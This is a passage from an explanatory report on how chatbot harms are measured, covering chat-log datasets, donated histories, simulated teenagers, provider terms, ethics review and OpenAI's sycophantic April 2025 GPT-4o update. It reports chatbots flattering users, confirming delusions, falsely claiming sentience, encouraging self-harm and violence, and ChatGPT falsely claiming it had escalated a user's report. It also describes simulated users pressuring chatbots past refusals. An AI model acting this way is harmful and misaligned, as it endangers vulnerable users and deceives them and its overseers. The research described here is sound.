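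Researchers still use WildChat nevertheless. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 conversations from the original version, almost two years and several generations of models after its last chat. Those conversations are enough to describe ways in which a chat can go wrong, but the failure rates may be very different for the models people use now.

Outsiders have also used WildChat to check a company's figures. Anthropic had estimated that about 4% of occupations use AI for at least three quarters of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) repeated the analysis with about 789,000 WildChat conversations and got 0.4%. It also found less use in education than Anthropic had. The two samples differ in their users, models and dates, so the comparison can't establish which estimate is right, but the tenfold gap shows how much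 such estimates can depend on whose conversations are included.

### Conversations that users have made public

Several chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of these links. They then used an automated browser to copy each page, and software to remove personal details. This gave them 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025.

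ShareChat has an advantage over WildChat because its users were on the real products and did not know that researchers would read their messages. Yan's team argues that people behave differently when they know they are being watched, which is a fair criticism of the free gateways. But people who share links choose what to share after they have seen the conversation. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The team presents the lower toxicity as a strength, but it may simply mean that people don't publish links to their most embarrassing or distressing chats.

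The coverage is also uneven. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations, while only 946 are with Claude, too few to say much about rare behavior.

Nobody asked the users for consent. American rules exempt some research on public information, and Yan's team had approval from an IRB. Still, someone who posts a link so that a few friends can read a conversation may not expect a university to copy it into a data set.

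Researchers can answer some questions with other public material instead of chats. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, studied Character.AI, where users design chatbots with their own personalities and share them. The team, which includes Damon McCoy of the NYU Ad Observatory, collected the descriptions of 5.76 million of these characters and analyzed 2,468 of them, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. Many of the characters were for romantic role-play in which the user had less power than the chatbot. The descriptions show what the characters' creators wanted, but not how the chatbots behaved in conversation. The researchers found their first 840,000 characters through a site map that Character.AI has since taken down.

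### Donated histories

A user's own history avoids some of these problems, because it contains ordinary conversations as well as those worth sharing, and the user had them before any researcher asked to see them. The GDPR gives people in the EU the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right to collect 138,000 conversations from 300 people.

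The researchers recruited users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded the conversations to the researchers' website, leaving out the file with their name and contact details. They were paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for other files. Half of them lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't give them a right to a copy of their data, but OpenAI lets users there download their histories too.

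The average participant gave the team about 2,750 exchanges, covering nearly two years of use, for $5. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million apparent users met the same entry requirements, and their conversations were much shorter.

The long histories let Karnam's team follow changes that a collection of single chats would miss. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, the share of conversations in which a participant followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Participants also asked the chatbot about health more often. The new model probably explains part of this, but participants were also gaining experience and trust, and the study has no comparison group that kept the old model.

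Donation brings its own selection bias. Karnam's participants were mostly men, mostly under 35 and all regular users who were willing to sell their conversations. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared the 237 surveyed Character.AI users who donated their chats with those who did not. Single people, longtime users and people who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to donate. People who used it more intensively and people with higher well-being were less likely to.

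The team corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each person is to donate and then adjusts the main results for it. The correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and it can't account for people who never answered the survey. If the most intensive users donate less often, safety researchers who rely on donated chats will tend to miss the people most likely to become dependent on a chatbot.

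Two other results look more encouraging, but both come from people who had already agreed to a good deal. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 425 of 767 people who had given researchers their ChatGPT histories later donated their Prolific records too. These donors used ChatGPT about as much as the non-donors. In the Swiss experiment *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 91.7% of 205 participants donated their conversations, but these were chats with the study's own chatbot rather than years of private messages. A clearer label and finer consent controls did not change how many donated, but people who had the controls often used them to limit what researchers could do with the data and how long they could keep it.

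Some donors give single transcripts instead of full histories. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused 553 transcripts that Angel Hwang and colleagues had collected from users of Character.AI and Replika, a companion app. They kept 145 after removing short transcripts and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. The 47 from Replika contained more than half of the messages because a few were extremely long. The transcripts did not include the settings users had chosen for their companions, so the researchers could not tell whether a reply on Character.AI was due to the model or to the character the user had chosen.

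Single transcripts can leave out earlier messages that a reply depends on. *RealCompanion* (2026), which published ten people's histories with an AI companion, found that 3.4% of sampled messages depended on something outside the current thread, typically more than 2,000 messages earlier. Stanford researchers who studied delusional chats also relied on logs that users gave them, because they needed to see how the conversations developed.

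Researchers can avoid the gaps in old logs by recruiting people to use a chatbot that the team runs. Chu's team also had 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. Participants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) received $75 for about two weeks of use and a survey, and could delete any message before the researchers analyzed it. Researchers get clear consent and complete records this way, but it costs far more per message than buying an old history, and participants know someone will read what they write.

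### Paid panels

Market research firms have also started to collect chat histories. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), Wang, Bilal and Zaman used data from Measure Protocol, which pays Americans to share data from their phones and online accounts. The dataset covers 2,626 people and more than 1.1 million messages to ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025. Measure Protocol removed direct identifiers before the researchers received the conversations.

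Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, used data from a far larger panel. The panel's 73,852 members, all in the United States, shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year, and the project analyzed 3.4 million of those conversations. It publishes only totals for adults, not individual conversations. A language model identified each conversation's subject from the user's messages alone, so the figures on subjects cannot show whether ChatGPT's answers were safe.

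A panel of this size gives outsiders figures to compare with the companies' statistics. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations. The share in Karnam's much smaller sample was 10.1%, though the two teams used different categories. In a separate analysis, Rutgers checked every conversation for health content and found it in 22%. That figure includes emotional support, which made up a fifth of those conversations, or about 4% of all conversations. OpenAI and its Harvard co-author had reported that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI undercounted, because the categories differ and one figure is a share of conversations while the other is a share of messages. But it is a good reason not to treat 1.9% as a measure of how often people turn to ChatGPT for support.

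### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions combined seven earlier collections into the AI Observatory, a public website on how people use chatbots. It covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025, according to Eileen Guo's *MIT Technology Review* article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, one of the Observatory's leaders, said "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports.

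The project reported that Anthropic's method for studying AI at work would leave out 48% of these conversations because they have nothing to do with work. The method is designed to sort conversations by occupational task, so leaving out a bedtime story is not an error. The 48% describes the Observatory's mix of users and models, not Claude's customers. The figure matters when someone treats a report about work as a description of everything people do with a chatbot, because conversations about loneliness, illness or a failing marriage are likely to be among those left out.

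The Observatory is independent of the companies, but it is not a representative sample. Its seven collections recruited users in different ways, so the overall percentages depend partly on how many conversations each collection contributed. It averages about five conversations per user and 470 per model, and many of the models are no longer in use. Combining the collections covers a wider range of users, but their biases may not cancel out.

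Sample size is a separate limit. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the chance that a random sample of *n* users includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to four of the samples, treating each as random, which is a generous assumption.

| Sample | Harm affects 1 user in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues (300 users) | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
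| Wang and colleagues (2,626 users) | 93% | 23% | 3% |
| AI Observatory (about 5,000 users) | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| Rutgers University (65,689 adults) | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 48% |

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so a harm that affected one in 100,000 of them would have affected 7,000 people. Even the Rutgers panel would have about a 50% chance of missing it. Researchers would also need many cases to estimate how common the harm is or to compare two models.

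### Simulated users

Teenagers are largely missing from these sources. Karnam's participants were all adults, Rutgers publishes figures only for adults, and OpenAI's public statistics leave out minors. An ethics board would also be unlikely to let researchers have a suicidal 14-year-old talk to a chatbot to test its responses, but researchers can have a model play the teenager instead.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, simulated 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians experienced in treating adolescents helped design the test, which began with 106 scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to a chatbot. For each scenario a clinician wrote the teenager's background, an opening message and facts to reveal later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, with instructions to write short, casual messages.

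At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. If the chatbot refused a request, for example, the teenager accepted the refusal in one copy, rephrased the request in another and applied emotional pressure in a third. Another model then graded each conversation against up to 22 safety criteria.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety, the rate fell to 24.9%. The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but made almost no difference to indirect signs of suicide risk, which the chatbots still mishandled 52% of the time. Without the instruction, pressure from the teenager raised failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, the same pattern as in Marta's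 case.

The copied conversations in SAFE-Teen are identical up to the user's reply, so the difference in failures comes from that reply (and from the randomness in the models' answers, which averages out over thousands of conversations). This is an advantage over any collection of real logs, where users who push back may differ in many ways from those who don't.

Simulation cannot show how often a harm happens. Clinicians chose the scenarios because they were risky, so the 43.3% cannot be used to estimate the share of real teenagers who receive a bad answer. Simulation also cannot show how a bad answer affects someone, and it is unlikely to reveal a harm that nobody has imagined, because the researchers decide what the simulated user will talk about.

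It is also uncertain how realistic the simulated teenager was. Clinicians rated GPT-5.6 Terra's performance "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments, but they were judging from their experience of teenagers in treatment, who may write differently to a chatbot late at night. The researchers also reached the models through APIs, which lack the age checks, memory and hidden instructions of a consumer app. A company could reasonably reply that its app does better than its API, but only the company has the logs needed to prove that.

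### What providers' terms forbid

Users generally don't need the chatbot maker's permission to download their own chat history and give it to a university. Providers' terms matter more when researchers use a model themselves, whether to offer the public free access to it, test it for failures or sort a million messages by topic. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2025.

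All five companies have rules against abusing their platforms, and these rules often forbid getting around a model's safeguards. Davidson's team concludes that independent tests of those safeguards would break such rules even when the tests serve the public. OpenAI must approve any use related to national security, but the team found no link for requesting approval. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A study of distressed users might fit that exception, but Anthropic would decide whether it does.

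OpenAI also bars using its services to classify people by their social behavior or personal traits, or to infer sensitive attributes. Karnam's team used GPT-4o to label the personal data that participants had disclosed and the relationships they had formed with ChatGPT. The work seems legitimate because the participants had consented to the research and the labels described conversations more than people, but a strict reader of the terms could object. Davidson's comparison covers the wording of the terms, not how often companies enforce them, but a researcher who depends on an account may avoid a borderline study anyway.

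Some of the restrictions have good reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict the use of their models to impersonate people, which would rule out a repeat of the Zurich experiment on Reddit. But the same broad wording can also prohibit a careful laboratory study whose participants have agreed to some deception. The companies have no duty to distinguish between the two kinds of study, though several proposals for safe harbors would require or encourage them to.

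### How ethics boards have treated this research

The published record contains little sign that ethics boards refuse research on chats or impose burdensome conditions on it. They presumably would if ethics review were the main obstacle to such research.

| Study | Material | Review it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Public links to conversations | IRB approval |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 donated histories | Approval by one institution's ethics board |
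| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) | Conversations between 1,983 recruited people and a model | Approval by the boards of two universities, both in August 2025 |
| Wang and colleagues | Purchased histories | Consent and removal of identifiers, with no ethics board named |
| Davidson and colleagues | Terms of service on company websites | University approval |

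The boards approved studies of very private material, including Karnam's, which examined people's conversations with ChatGPT about their health. Review did not make that study slow either, since the team finished collecting data in January 2026 and a conference accepted its paper the same year.

Boards and institutions differ in what they review. Davidson's team obtained approval from the University of Bath to read five companies' published terms, although this would not count as research on human subjects under the Common Rule. Wang and her colleagues work for Stripe Partners, a private firm in Britain, and their section on ethics describes no board, although they analyzed thousands of people's conversations about money and illness. The gap in ethics review between companies and universities therefore exists even when the company does not make a chatbot. The political study needed two approvals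 for one experiment because its researchers worked at two universities, while Karnam's paper, with authors at four institutions, mentions only one approval.

Published papers are a poor guide to how much research the boards prevent, because they don't include studies that a board refused or that a doctoral student abandoned after months of revisions. Good figures on how long boards take to review studies of chat logs are scarce, so researchers who complain of delays may be right about their own universities. The papers do show that boards have approved large studies of private chats once researchers had the data.

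Ethics review can still limit what happens to the data afterwards. Karnam's team promised not to share the histories and, following its board's suggestions, to delete them within three years of finishing the project. These promises protect people who sold two years of their conversations for $5 and may not have remembered everything in them. They also mean that a team doubting the finding about ChatGPT's suggestions will have to recruit its own 300 users, whereas anyone can download WildChat and check what Zhao's team did with it.

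## Who detects harms that appear only in real use

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but some users had begun to lose touch with reality weeks earlier, and others did so for months afterwards. The company stored most of these users' conversations, while outsiders had a few that users or their families gave them.

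### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new model before release. Staff ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions. Experienced employees talked to the model to judge its manner, a step they called a "vibe check". Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered suicide and health. Finally, the company gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it.

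The update did well on automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some employees who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results with users.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people who tried the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened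 a Slack channel to discuss it.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which taught the model to produce more of what people approved of. The company then judged the result partly by whether people approved, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and testing. Michelle Meyer defends company experiments on the grounds that a company learns more by testing a change than by simply imposing it, but that holds only if the test measures the harm in question.

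Users complained as soon as the update reached everyone. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's staff had seen enough by Sunday to change the model's hidden instructions that night, and they started restoring the previous version on Monday. No ethics board or university laboratory could have ended the problem so fast.

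But the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. Public complaints about absurd compliments led OpenAI to withdraw the worst version, but they did much less to help people who spent many hours a day with the chatbot and were coming to believe that they had made a great discovery or were talking to spirits.

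OpenAI had seen the first signs of those cases in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The company also had the conversations themselves, but its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

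It is also debatable how far this harm was emergent, meaning that nobody could have foreseen it in testing. In 2020, OpenAI employees worried about Replika, which used the company's technology and whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. But nobody could learn in advance how weeks of flattery would affect people, or how many it would affect.

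### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Six months after OpenAI withdrew the update, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported rates for the problem. The last column below applies those rates to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
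| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI's staff first wrote detailed definitions of each problem and had outside clinicians review them. Then, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety team analyzed a statistical sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release in August 2025. OpenAI did not give the size of the sample or the error rate of its detection system. It warned that the estimates could change materially and that later ones might not be comparable, which makes them a poor baseline for measuring improvement.

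As with Clio, error rates matter a great deal here because the problems are so rare. Let *p* be the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, *s* the share of those users whom the system catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share of users it flags is then

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If the system flags 0.07% of users and catches 80% of real cases, the true share depends on how often it wrongly flags healthy users. If it wrongly flags one in 5,000 of them, the true share is about 0.06%. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000, the true share is only 0.025%, less than half the share flagged. The system could also miss many people who never say anything explicit. OpenAI acknowledged this tradeoff and compared it to screening for a rare disease, but did not say whether it had corrected its figures.

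The estimates also mix mild cases with severe ones. At the volume OpenAI reported for July 2025, 0.01% of messages is about 1.8 million a week, or an average of three or four for each person flagged for psychosis or mania. Most of those people were probably not in a spiral lasting thousands of messages.

The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people develop psychosis without using a chatbot, and among hundreds of millions of users, some will show signs of it in any week. OpenAI published no comparison with March or April, which could have shown whether the number rose with the sycophantic updates and fell after GPT-5. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because that range describes how many people are vulnerable, while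 OpenAI counted those who showed signs in one week.

Outsiders can check how ChatGPT answers people in distress more easily than they can count those people. OpenAI estimated that its October update had cut undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews products for children, and psychiatrists at Stanford University ran a separate comparison that month. They also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o, but said it failed to notice harmful patterns across a long conversation. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on its own tests of long conversations. Reliability is partly a matter of opinion here, since the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

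### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic searched its chats for a broader problem, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call "disempowerment" in *Who's in Charge?*. They used Clio, the company's tool for turning chats into grouped summaries, to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could distort the user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgment with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They mainly measured this potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person later believed or did.

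A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three problems in every remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Distortion of reality was rated severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two problems was rarer. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the traffic.

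In the worst groups of conversations, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. Users usually asked for this validation and built on it, and few questioned it. Some then acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. The team found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had taken an action they regretted or that did not reflect their values. These are probably underestimates, because the team could count a consequence only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

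The sample is large enough to make chance a minor concern. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and random variation would change it by only about plus or minus 6% of its value. The ratings are a bigger source of doubt. They fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones, which are the ones the headline figure counts. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

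Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot did something wrong, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, however well ChatGPT responded. Anthropic's 0.076% therefore does not confirm OpenAI's 0.07%.

Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, a limit they attribute to privacy restrictions. If Marta had discussed her lithium in a new chat every evening, they would have seen her three weeks as about twenty separate conversations, and perhaps none of them would have looked alarming alone. Anthropic can link conversations to accounts when it investigates misuse. For this study it chose more privacy, and so missed some of the slow harms that are hardest for anyone else to see.

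The team also examined conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of two new models, but a change in who submitted ratings could also explain it. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relies on ratings to detect this harm may see them improve as the harm grows. OpenAI had used the same kind of approval to train and test its April update.

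### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of chatbot delusions, began with people who already knew that something had gone wrong. The researchers, including Jared Moore and several others at Stanford, collected chat logs from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that let them describe their experience and upload their chats. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them emotionally, which removed identifying details before sharing the logs. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events in their chats.

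An IRB approved the study, whose material was highly sensitive. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The National Science Foundation funded part of the work, so the Common Rule applied directly and not just through university policy. OpenAI gave the team a donation and free use of its models, but the team still had to get the chats from the 19 people.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing isolation or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context.

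To check these labels, the team's own members labeled 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement one would expect by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The human labelers scored 0.613 with one another, and the model scored 0.566 against the human majority. The model and the majority gave the same answer 77.9% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.566, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance.

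Agreement between the model and people varied widely around the average. It was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so the counts for that code are nearly useless. For the most serious codes, two researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. They did not check the rest of the logs in the same way, so they may have missed some indirect references to suicide.

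Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and falsely claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. It encouraged violent thoughts more often. Moore and colleagues mostly report a third of cases, though one passage of their paper gives 17%. One man believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend. When he wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there, the chatbot suggested reviving her first and then taking revenge with her beside him.

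When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write them, and we can't tell which from the logs. The logs do show the order of events over months, which Anthropic's single conversations could not. Interviews and news reports corroborated some of what the participants said had happened to them.

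The study may show how such spirals develop, but it cannot show how common they are. Its 19 participants had recognized the harm, or their families had, and were willing to share the evidence, and the team left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it is hard to tell which of the 28 behaviors are dangerous and which occur in any long chat. Four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to later models.

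### How many users a study needs

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that is right, a random sample of 5,000 users, roughly the number in the AI Observatory's combined collections, would contain 3.5 such users on average. It would usually contain between one and seven, and about 3% of the time it would contain none. Researchers who found one case would estimate the rate at 0.02%, and those who found seven at 0.14%.

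Estimating a rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

users. For *p* = 0.0007 and *r* = 0.1, *n* is about 550,000.

It takes far fewer users to notice a large change. Suppose the rate is *p*₁ before a model update and *p*₂ after it, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. They need about

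*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

users in each period. If the rate doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%, *n* is about 34,000.

| Rate before the change | Cases expected in 5,000 users | Users needed to estimate the rate within a tenth | Users needed in each period to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 7.5 | 260,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.07% | 3.5 | 550,000 | 34,000 |
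| 0.001% | 0.05 | 38 million | 2.4 million |

These figures assume that researchers draw a new random sample of that week's users each time, that one user's case does not affect another's, and that they recognize every case without error. Real studies don't fully meet these assumptions. If a detection system also wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, detecting a doubling would take about 50,000 users per period instead of 34,000.

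An outside panel can be large enough to detect a doubling in the rate of harm. Rutgers University's panel has 65,689 adults, and if all of them used ChatGPT in a given week, about 46 would show signs of psychosis or mania. People in crisis may be less likely to join a panel, which would make any estimate of the rate too low. But if they are half as likely to join both before and after an update, the estimate would still double when the true rate doubled. Outsiders are therefore better placed to notice a sudden increase in harm than to measure how many people it affects, provided they check the panel's chats for signs of harm soon enough.

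In April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so OpenAI could have reached a sample of 34,000 with about one in 15,000 of its users. Processing ten conversations from each would have cost about $170 at the price Anthropic reported for Clio in 2024. OpenAI has not published the size of its A/B test, and delusions that take weeks to develop might not have appeared before the test ended. Still, it could have run the same check on all its users in March, when the emails arrived. It had no working detector for distress and had not decided to use one.

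### Journalists, lawsuits and a court order

Reporters, working without company data, established much of what the public knows about these harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Like Moore's study, the list cannot show how common such crises are, but reporters could speak to families and confirm what happened after the chats ended, including hospital stays and deaths, which OpenAI's estimates do not cover.

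Some of this work has required little more than a user's transcript and tools that were already available. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent about a month in 2025 believing that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. Kashmir Hill wrote about him in the *New York Times* and put him in touch with Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. With Brooks's permission, Adler analyzed his ChatGPT transcript of more than a million words (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). He ran it through some of the safety tools that OpenAI and MIT had released in March, before the worst of Brooks's experience, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

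Brooks also tried to report the problem. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately, it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. According to Adler, both claims were false. A user could believe he had warned the company when he had told only the chatbot.

Lawsuits can bring out evidence that a company would not publish. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody had intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT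 urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

If the parents' figures are right, OpenAI's software was scoring messages for self-harm before the company, according to the Times, began searching conversations for it. Both claims can be true, because software can score every message without anyone using the scores to look for people in danger. But a complaint presents only one side of a case, and one family's evidence cannot show how many other users had hundreds of flagged messages or how many of those flags were mistakes.

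A different lawsuit forced OpenAI to disclose far more conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement. In May 2025 a judge ordered it to preserve its ChatGPT output, including temporary chats that it normally deletes after 30 days. The programmer Simon Willison called this very worrying in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. The company replied, in a letter quoted by Willison (2025), that courts do not let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". A higher judge upheld the order in January 2026.

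The publishers' lawyers were therefore due to receive about 4,000 times as many conversations as Moore and colleagues had. If severe reality distortion were as common in them as in Anthropic's sample, they would include about 15,000 cases. But the lawyers want to know whether ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, and court rules limit what they may do with the logs. The sample also ends in November 2024, before the sycophantic updates. The public will probably learn nothing about delusions from it.

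OpenAI objected that the order would force it to give users' data to the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants. The objection has some merit, since users did not expect strangers to read their chats, even with the names removed. Still, the order shows that a company can prepare a random sample of this size for outsiders when a court requires it. The publishers could ask for the chats because they had a legal claim against OpenAI, but a psychiatrist studying delusions has no such claim.

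### What companies do with what they see

Access to logs largely determines who can measure how common a harm is, since nobody outside OpenAI could have produced its prevalence estimates. But OpenAI had full access in March 2025 and still learned about the delusions from emails. Logs help only if someone decides what to look for in them, has the staff to follow up and can get the company to act on the findings.

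OpenAI's joint study with MIT found in March that the heaviest users tended to fare worst. Safety researchers at the company suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to a passage of the Times investigation that the MIT Media Lab reproduced, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe cases emerged months later. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a break reminder would barely inconvenience users even if the doubts turned out to be right.

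Commercial pressure also continued after the crisis. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its estimates, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, a kind of target that an IRB, despite its own faults, does not have to meet.

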